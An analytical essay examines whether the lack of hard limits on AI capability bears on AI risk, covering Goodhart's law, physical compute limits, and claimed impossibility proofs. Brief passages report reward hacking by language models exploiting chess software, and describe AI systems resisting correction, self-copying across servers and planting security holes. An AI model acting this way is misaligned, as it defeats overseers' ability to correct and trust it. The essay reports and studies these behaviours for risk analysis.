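# Whether the absence of hard limits on AI capability supports or undercuts the case that advanced AI is dangerous

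## What is the argument about limits, and what would refute it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Since at least the 1960s, some researchers have argued that such machines could eventually outdo people at nearly all of it. In the classic version of the idea, from 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a term that now covers any rapid growth in capability that occurs because AI systems build better AI systems. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), takes Good's passage as its starting point.

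The case that advanced AI is dangerous assumes that AI can become more capable than it is now, so people who make the case often add that there is no hard limit on its capability. Some critics reply that limits do exist, others that the lack of a known limit proves nothing, and a few that a world without limits would be safer. People disagree partly because they use the phrase "no hard limit" for at least three different claims.

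### Capability and its limits

Capability is how well a system can achieve results across tasks, whatever its goals. A locksmith who lets a tenant back in could use the same capability to rob the house.

A hard limit is a bound set by physics, mathematics or logic that no engineering can remove. For example, no train can travel faster than light. Practical limits come from money, energy, data, time or current technique, and they may move. The top speed on an old railway line is a practical limit, because new track can raise it. Headroom is the gap between human performance and the best possible performance on a task. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child can play it perfectly. Chess has a good deal, which became clear when programs overtook the world champions.

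A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions differ on how large the gap must be. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), compares the system with whole organisations. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report fixes the date because better tools and schooling keep raising the human level. The definition matters here because a limit that ruled out Chalmers's superintelligence might still leave plenty of room for DeepMind's.

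### Goodhart's law

The case for danger depends on an AI's goals as well as its capability. A school illustrates the problem with goals. The school wants its pupils to learn, but learning is hard to measure, so it watches test scores instead. Learning is the true goal, which in AI means what the designers want. The test score is a proxy, the measurable stand-in that designers train or tell a system to maximise. Scores usually track learning fairly well. But suppose the school ties teachers' pay to the scores and drops every lesson that does not raise them. It has increased the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly someone selects options for a high proxy score. Teachers drill for the test, and the scores become a worse guide to what pupils have learned.

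Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal once someone strongly optimises it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, in an article on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers lean on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

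- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, so a team that drafts basketball players by height alone (the example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019)) gets players who are less good than their height suggested.
- **Extremal:** pushing the proxy to an extreme leads into conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge misreads winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
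- **Causal:** someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, as a teacher does who raises pupils' marks by altering the register.
- **Adversarial:** another party with goals of its own games the proxy, as in the perhaps legendary story of colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

AI developers face the same problem. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, a model trained to grade answers may reward length itself. Selecting for its grades will then yield longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this as an example of the causal variant in AI. The models it tested were too weak to manipulate their proxy on purpose, but the paper warns that stronger ones may.

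Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy by a route the designers did not want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) recounts the best-known case, in which an AI player of the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. The paper also describes a more recent case, in which language models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess program and often exploited flaws in the software around the game once they inferred that they could not win by legal play.

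El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the gap between proxy and true goal is critical to whether over-optimising is merely useless or actively harmful. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth has a heavy tail and height doesn't, since plenty of people are a thousand times richer than their neighbour but nobody is ten times as tall.

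### The case for danger as a chain

Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. The case for danger supposes that alignment is hard, and it has five steps:

1. Capability can go far beyond human level.
2. It will.
3. The goals that these systems pursue will be imperfect.
4. Stronger pursuit of imperfect goals does more harm.
5. People will not catch and correct the harm in time.

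*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) gives a shorter version of the argument with two premises, roughly that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Dividing the argument into five steps makes it easier to see which step an objection applies to.

Unlike step 1, which is about what is possible, step 2 is a forecast, and its supporters mostly extrapolate. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten more years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial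 Superintelligence* (2025) rests on a similar expectation, that a few more years of such progress might well take AI far beyond human level in nearly all domains.

A critic can grant that such machines are possible and still reject the forecast. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers says a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban could also prevent superintelligence, even if it is possible.

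For step 3, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward signal used in training usually fails to capture everything the designers want, and that training data never cover every situation a system will meet. Maier and colleagues argue that even a perfectly written objective would not be enough, because finite data and computing power always keep the trained model from fully achieving it.

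Step 4 involves Goodhart's law. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with formalising the worry that leaving some human preferences out of a system's goal can be catastrophic when the system uses its resources optimally. Maier and colleagues connect this to loss of control. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources, so on their account strong optimisation of a flawed goal will also favour resistance to correction. This leads into step 5, for which Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI system might copy itself across the world's servers, win people's trust, acquire money, or plant security holes in the code it writes for others.

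The claim that AI has no hard limits is directly relevant only to step 1. The fact that physics permits a very capable machine is not evidence about whether a company will build one, what goal training will give it, or whether anyone will notice in time when it goes wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats catastrophe as a product of conditional probabilities, and the same treatment works for the five steps:

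P(catastrophe by this route) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each factor is the probability of a step given the steps before it. If every factor were 0.8, for illustration, the product would be about 0.33. Proof that capability can go far beyond human level would raise the first factor to 1 and the product to about 0.41. For a reader who already put the first factor at 0.9, the same proof would raise the product by only a ninth.

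The product covers only one route to disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes another, in which a system that is aligned at the start pursues rapid growth, the growth turns out to be wrecking the climate, and the system resists when people try to change course. Refuting step 3 would therefore defeat the chain without showing that advanced AI is safe.

### Three readings of "no hard limits"

**"No limit has been proved"** describes the present state of knowledge, and taken literally it is false. Chalmers grants that relativity and quantum mechanics, or even just a finite supply of energy, rule out endless growth in speed and intelligence. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. People who say no limit has been proved presumably mean that nobody has proved one low enough to matter. If they are right, step 1 is possible but unproven,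 because a low limit might exist that nobody has found. Proof of a limit at or just above human level would refute step 1.

How much an open question helps either side of a dispute depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning who must supply evidence and loses the argument or the decision without it. Chalmers gives both sides a burden, since opponents of the intelligence explosion must say where the case for it fails, and proponents must argue that no obstacle will prevent it. Bengio and colleagues, who are concerned with regulation, want developers of the most advanced systems to show that their plans keep risks acceptable.

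**No limit near human level.** This reading is a claim about the world, and it is the one the chain needs. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper bound on intelligence. Bengio and colleagues see "no fundamental reason" for progress to halt at human abilities, and note that AI has already passed them in strategy games and in predicting how proteins fold. If this reading is true, step 1 holds in principle and the dispute moves to step 2. The chain could still fail there, because, as Chalmers mentions, higher intelligence may be possible in principle but people may not be clever enough to build it.

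If the reading is false, step 1 as written fails, but that might be less reassuring than it sounds. A machine only as intelligent as one able person could still run much faster than a person, and its owners could make millions of copies. Chalmers expects that a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues call a plateau near human intelligence unlikely at least for collectives of AI systems, so collectives might pass that level even if single systems did not.

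One version of the argument is that AI capability could grow forever. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) slides into this claim in a single sentence, from denying that human intelligence is the ceiling to denying "that there is any limit to intelligence at all". The first denial has decent support, but known physics counts against the second. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) objected that the same logic, applied to Moore's law (the long-running trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors), would end in transistors smaller than the Planck length, a scale at which current physics breaks down. This is a fair objection to endless growth, but it doesn't show that growth would stop near human level.

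If AI capability had no limit, step 1 would follow. The existence of a limit implies very little unless we know where it is. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) points out that AI does not need unlimited capability to be dangerous, in reply to critics who argue from the impossibility of endless growth. Capability vastly above the human level would be enough.

### What a refutation would need

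A hard limit on AI is the highest capability that any machine can reach. It refutes the case for danger only if it is lower than the capability at which serious harm begins. A limit a million times above human level would not refute any step of the argument.

H may also be lower than talk of superintelligence suggests. AI systems need only a few specific capabilities to cause a catastrophe, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), and a system that can break into computers or create bioweapons is a serious threat even if it cannot iron a shirt. In that case, a limit at human level would refute step 1, and therefore the chain, but much of the danger would remain.

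Nobody knows H precisely. It presumably depends on the quality of human defences and the number of copies running. Maier and colleagues hold that no one can locate in advance either the point at which Goodhart's law takes effect or the capability at which control fails. A physicist who calculated L exactly would therefore still be unable to tell from that figure alone whether it was low enough. Maier and colleagues call for a "principled limit" that people would impose by stopping training early or restricting the size of models, because they do not expect a natural limit to take effect in time.

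Discovering that no limit exists would not refute the chain by itself, because that discovery is consistent with step 1. In the arithmetic above, it would raise p₁ to 1 and leave the other factors unchanged. A critic has to lower one of those other factors. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive, and only one concerns hard limits. It is a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and even there the barrier might be a practical one. In the other three, humanity bans the research, the systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. All three could happen even if capability had no limit.

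The absence of limits raises p₁, so it could count against the danger only if it also lowered a later factor. If nothing limits what machines can achieve, perhaps nothing limits what people can learn either, or how well they can align AI systems and defend themselves against the ones that go wrong.

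## How far above human ability do the physical limits lie?

Physics sets a maximum rate at which a computer with a given amount of energy can compute. Capability therefore cannot grow forever, and the open question is how far above human ability the limit lies.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information takes energy. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the output doesn't show which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it, so the computer has lost information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that this information has to go somewhere, because the laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one. If it is no longer in the computer's memory, it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

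The minimum heat for each erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin) this gives:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. At the physical minimum energy per bit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

AI chips mostly do arithmetic, so the next step is to convert erasures into arithmetic operations. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, does this for 8-bit numbers. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one discards 8 bits, and the steps in between discard a few more. The paper rounds the total to ten erasures per operation, which puts the ceiling at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimates that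 the chips of early 2025 managed about 10¹³ operations per joule, six and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower.

This ceiling could be too high or too low. Landauer's minimum applies to infinitely slow erasure, so a chip that works at a useful speed must use more energy to erase each bit. But a computer does not have to erase anything. Lloyd cites a 1973 result by Charles Bennett that any computation can run entirely on reversible operations, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. In principle these avoid Landauer's minimum altogether, although today's AI chips do not work that way.

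Lloyd's own bound also covers reversible computers. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and splitting the work among many processors does not raise the total. If a one-kilogram laptop could devote its entire mass-energy (E = mc²) to logic, it would perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier calculated roughly a quarter of that, though Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Lloyd also warns that engineers may never reach such limits. His bound is enough to refute the claim that no limit exists, but it has little other use because it is some 35 orders of magnitude above any plausible figure for a human brain.

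### A brain at 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare it with Landauer's ceiling, we also need to know how much computing it does, which is much harder to establish. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do.

The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. This makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He consulted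 more than 30 experts, who disagreed.

If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The physical limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule is 600,000 times higher.

| Operations per second | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Distance below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | about 8 orders of magnitude |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | about 6 orders of magnitude |
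| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 4 orders of magnitude |

The limit also depends on circuit design. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal 20-watt computer could perform about 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, but only about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier designs that chips currently use. With those designs, the gap shrinks to a factor of 10,000 for his best guess and 100 for the highest estimate in the table.

These figures describe what would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and counts the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better engineer might use fewer. If better software could match a brain with fewer operations, the physical limits would lie further above human ability than the table suggests.

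Machines can also use more power. At the 2025 figure of 10¹³ operations per joule, chips drawing a gigawatt could in theory perform 10²² operations per second. That is ten million times Carlsmith's best guess for one brain, and it requires no improvement in technology.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought tried to estimate how much effective compute could grow in total. It considered software, chip technology and the number of chips separately, and set aside human constraints such as regulation.

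| Source of growth | Room for growth | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 orders of magnitude | compare AI training with human learning, then add room for improvement on the brain |
| Chip technology | about 6 | compare present chips with Landauer's limit |
| Chip production, energy captured on Earth | about 5 | give AI 100 times its share of electricity, then capture 3,000 times more energy with solar power |
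| Chip production, all the sun's output | about 14 | multiply the Earth-based figure by a further billion |

Adding the rows gives 12 orders of magnitude for software alone, 18 with better chips, and 23 with also more chips on Earth or 32 with all the sun's energy. Forethought calls this a rough research note and warns that it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

Some rows are more certain than others. The sun's output and Landauer's formula are well established, though the number of erasures per operation is approximate. The software figure is much more speculative, and every total depends on it.

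For its software estimate, Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, which matches thirty years at Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ per second. It also assumes that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ operations to train, because it expects the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations accomplishes about as much as one of the brain's, AI training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Human learning is not optimal either, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to fit the brain into a body. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this, for a total of 9 to 15, and uses the midpoint of 12.

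The 10²⁹ figure looks high next to published estimates for real models. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, outside estimates run from about 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ operations. Using those estimates instead reduces the gap between AI and human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to between 2.6 and 3.8, and the midpoint for software from 12 to between 9.6 and 10.8. This correction is fair only if a model trained with that many operations learns as much as a person does in thirty years. If it learns less, its software is further behind the brain, and has more room to improve, than these lower figures imply.

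Carlsmith's uncertainty about how much computation the brain needs moves the figure by another two orders of magnitude in either direction. Even if every doubtful number goes against Forethought, software could still multiply effective compute by about 40,000. This case assumes that the brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, that Grok 4 took only 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that better learning adds just 4 orders of magnitude. However, the minimum of 4 orders of magnitude for better learning is a judgement rather than a measurement.

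### The limits that bind first

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, sees a wall much closer than any of this. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do everything people can. (He later said that an AI model produced over 95% of the essay's text from his dictated thoughts.)

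He mainly argues that computers have to move data as well as do arithmetic, and that the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. A processor's larger caches, which are stores of fast memory on the chip, use the same technology as its smallest one but run slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources and memory fills more and more of the chip. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, but the memory couldn't supply them with data. Landauer's formula leaves all of this out, so the limit for a practical machine may be well below 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, which weakens Forethought's figure for chips.

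Dettmers also argues that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as calculating with 16-bit numbers, then 8-bit, then 4-bit. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" without better chips to offset the rising cost of larger models. He doubts that a superintelligence could restore the trend, because he thinks each further step of progress requires exponentially more resources than the last.

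His own research on the best number formats supports part of this. He gives no comparable calculation for chips as a whole, and Forethought cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that current chip technology could still become about 200 times more efficient. His claim of "never" also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world cost too much to collect. A system that surpassed people at everything except physical work would therefore not refute his claim, even if it were dangerous.

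He also argues that human intelligence has already reached a physical limit, since a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for herself and her child if both had larger brains. Even if that is right, this limit on a mother's energy does not apply to AI, because data centres draw their power from the grid.

In a reply titled *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, Dan Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes low-level GPU code, argues mainly that developers waste most of their existing hardware's capacity (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical performance, and running the finished models often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

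Fu's figures are a good reason to doubt that the wall is one or two years away, but the gains they suggest would bring us only a little closer to Landauer's limit. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would increase performance fivefold, and no real system reaches 100%. Dettmers and Fu debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed data movement and Fu stressed unused performance. They are probably describing partly the same problem, because some of a chip's performance goes unused while it waits for data. They disagree about how much of that waiting better software can remove.

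Earlier predictions of a memory wall give some reason for caution. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, an article in the magazine Asterisk noted that over twenty years the arithmetic speed of chips had grown 90,000-fold and memory bandwidth only 30-fold. By the article's calculation, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 if memory became the bottleneck, a world that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The name is weak evidence of how much computing power the model was trained with, but the article had also listed ways around the bottleneck. One was FlashAttention, a method co-invented by Fu that tripled the training speed of GPT-2 by reducing how often the model accessed memory.

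**Data** may run short before chips do. In *Will scaling work*, a debate between a sceptic and a believer, the sceptic calculates that developers have 100,000 times less text than scaling would require. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people learn from far less data than AI systems do, so more efficient methods must be possible. It concludes that a shortage would slow developers down only until they found one. The human example shows that such a method exists, but not how long developers will take to find it.

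Power is a more immediate constraint. In November 2026, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis (2026) described the American data-centre build-out for 2027 as largely locked in. It considered a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to the 2028 build-out. Such a freeze would be a political obstacle, which politicians could remove, though they could also add others.

**Money** limits how long spending on AI can keep growing at its current rate. Genewein and colleagues put this growth at a factor of 2.5 a year, which compounds to almost a hundredfold in five years. Yudkowsky and Soares put annual private investment in AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A hundred times that would be tens of trillions, a large share of world economic output. Growth at this rate must therefore end within several years, whatever physics allows.

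Progress in efficiency could continue for longer. If Anyone Builds It reports that leading AI hardware has been getting 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, chips would use up Epoch's factor of 200 in about 16 years and reach Forethought's version of Landauer's ceiling in about 44. The book also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, reducing it by twelve orders of magnitude would take about 27 years. Dettmers would reject both extrapolations, and AI systems that speed up research might shorten these times.

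### From computation to ability

None of these numbers measures ability. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 400 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. It was still far less capable than a person, because nobody had the necessary software. Carlsmith says that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the brain's abilities given the right program, which may be very hard to create.

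More computation also brings diminishing improvements. Asterisk describes a relationship that OpenAI found in 2020, in which ten times the compute lowers a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) by about 11%. At that rate, a million times the compute would roughly halve the loss, though the relationship may not hold that far. It is hard to say how halving the loss would affect a model's ability to run a company or design a virus. In any case, a million times the compute does not make a system a million times more intelligent in any measurable sense.

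So a physical ceiling on computation is weak evidence of where ability stops. Abilities might level off long before the computing power runs out, and some results may be mathematically impossible for any computer to reach. But the physics makes it unlikely that machines will stall near human level for lack of computation. The brain runs on 20 watts, and even the least favourable figures above leave room for a hundredfold gain in efficiency. The case for a limit near human level therefore has to rest on something else, such as how ability responds to extra computing power.

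Both sides can treat the physical ceiling as irrelevant. For those who fear advanced AI, a ceiling far above the level at which serious harm begins protects nobody. Dettmers thinks engineers will run out of affordable improvements long before they get near it. These positions don't conflict over the physics, but they differ on how long the practical limits will hold.

The record of such limits favours neither side completely. Engineers have worked around many of them, but spending cannot grow indefinitely, and nothing guarantees a new source of progress when that growth ends. A ten-year stall would give people more time to work on alignment, but it would not show that superintelligence is impossible. Even *If Anyone Builds It* allows that AI techniques might hit some sort of wall and give humanity a respite.

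## Has anyone proved a limit on what machines can do?

Some problems are beyond every computer, however fast. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many more such theorems, some about the limits of proof and learning and others about whether people could predict or contain a superhuman AI. But step 1 of the case for danger fails only if a mathematical limit keeps machines at or near human level. Several authors claim to have found such a limit.

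### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no list of axioms can prove every true statement of arithmetic, provided that a computer could check the proofs and the axioms prove nothing false. His proof constructs a statement that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this statement". If the axioms proved it, it would be false, but they prove nothing false. So the statement is true and the axioms don't prove it.

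The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates people from machines. A machine that does mathematics by fixed rules is equivalent to a list of axioms, so there is a true statement that it can't prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose extended the argument and concluded, in a passage that *Paradigms for computation* quotes, that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound calculation procedure".

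The argument depends on the word "knowably", because a person can see that the machine's Gödel statement is true only if she knows that the machine's rules never prove a falsehood. People can't be certain that even their own reasoning is sound, which *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes as a core objection to Lucas and Penrose. Gödel's theorem is consistent with the brain running a procedure that sometimes goes wrong, or a sound one that nobody can verify.

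Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right about the brain, Penrose's argument doesn't count against artificial intelligence in general. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers could try to build a device that uses them. His argument would therefore count only against AI on ordinary computers, which is the only kind companies build at present.

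Panigrahy and Sharan use Gödel's method to prove something narrower. They consider systems that can either answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assumes that it is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

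They prove that no system can have all three. Suppose system A judges whether programs always halt. The proof constructs a program G that takes as input a program P and a record of A at work. G checks whether the record really shows A concluding that P always halts. If it doesn't, G stops at once. If it does, G runs P on the same input and then outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because it only runs programs that halt. But A can never report that G halts. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that report, and G would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So people who trust A can prove that G halts, even though A can't give an answer.

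This proof is sound, but its definition of human-level is very strict. A system that outperformed everyone at everything else would still fail the definition because of G. The people's advantage also comes from assuming that A is accurate. A second machine that made the same assumption could prove the same thing about G, although there would be a similar problem that it could not solve. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to separate people from all AI systems.

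### A brain too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), claim that artificial general intelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They add that no machine will ever reach even the general cognitive performance of a crow. Their argument has four premises:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
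2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

In their sense, a complex system's behaviour depends on its longer history, and averaging over time and space loses information about that behaviour. Turbulence is one of their examples. They think conversation is also complex in this sense, and that developers therefore have no stable distribution from which to draw adequate training examples. The second edition, published in 2025, keeps the core argument.

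Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects mainly to the third premise. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no known type of mathematical model works for complex systems, but they have not proved that a new type is impossible. Rapaport also notes that one of the books they cite on complex systems calls such systems algorithmic. The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason, since the laws of thermodynamics rule out even designs nobody has thought of. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a new kind of model would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, which makes such a model look unlikely but not impossible.

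The first premise is even weaker. Rapaport distinguishes copying how a brain works from matching what it does, and most AI researchers want only the second. The match doesn't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it, and a car that causes fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

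Language is a good test of the premise because Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of it as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Language models now hold long conversations on most subjects, although their developers never built a model that predicts what a speaker's brain will do. This shows that a machine can do a great deal with language without emulating a human brain, even if, as Landgrebe and Smith could answer, this ability falls short of mastery.

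### Learning human behaviour from data

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove formally that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that realistic computers could solve only small cases.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under idealised conditions. She can draw examples that pair a situation with what a person did in it. She must use these to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to new situations in a human-like way. The program only has to do slightly better than random choice.

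The proof connects her task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives examples of inputs and outputs, along with a promise that either a short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must determine which is true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Anyone could run it on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The program would beat chance if and only if a perfect short program existed. The method would therefore make an intractable problem easy, so no such method can exist.

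Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this reasoning. The proof needs a method that works on any examples a computer can generate efficiently. Dr. Ingenia needs one that works only on examples of human behaviour, which are highly structured. For example, chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that random dots lack. A method could therefore work on human behaviour and fail on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples.

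Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The same proof would then show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, which they have done well since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Defenders might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic scrambling functions, whose outputs no learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can compute these functions in their heads. They would need pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. He claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable.

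Other arguments have the same gap. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) classified prominent objections to language models by the type of limit they invoke. It found that even the objections researchers can state formally are far from proven, usually because the relevant cognitive science is undeveloped or because a worst-case result doesn't settle typical cases.

### Problems whose cost explodes

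The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. Nobody knows a method that solves every case exactly without the work growing extremely fast as the list gets longer. Most theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. A fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for a large family of others, including the problems that protect encrypted messages.

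Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, finds hard problems reassuring. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he argues that they surround any AI, just as they surround people, and that greater intelligence does not help against them. He suggests that engineers could use hard problems to confine AI systems, much as cryptographers use them to keep out attackers.

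Extra computing power helps little when the number of steps needed to solve a problem doubles with each added item, as it roughly does for the classic exact method of solving the travelling salesman problem. If *n* items take 2ⁿ steps, multiplying the available computing by *k* adds log₂ *k* items. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a thousandfold increase adds about ten, so a computer that could handle 50 cities could now handle about 60.

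| Gain in computing | Cost doubles with each item | Cost grows with the square of the number of items |
|---|---|---|
| a thousandfold | 10 more items | 32 times as many |
| a millionfold | 20 more items | 1,000 times as many |
| a billionfold | 30 more items | 32,000 times as many |

Even the 32 orders of magnitude in Forethought's most generous total would add only about 106 items in the middle column.

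But very few people planning a route need the exact answer to the worst possible case. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern points out that programs have found the shortest tour for a case with 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, a program had come within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007, an error of less than half a kilometre per 1,000 kilometres. These programs exploit the structure of real maps, and for the largest maps they stop at a nearly perfect route.

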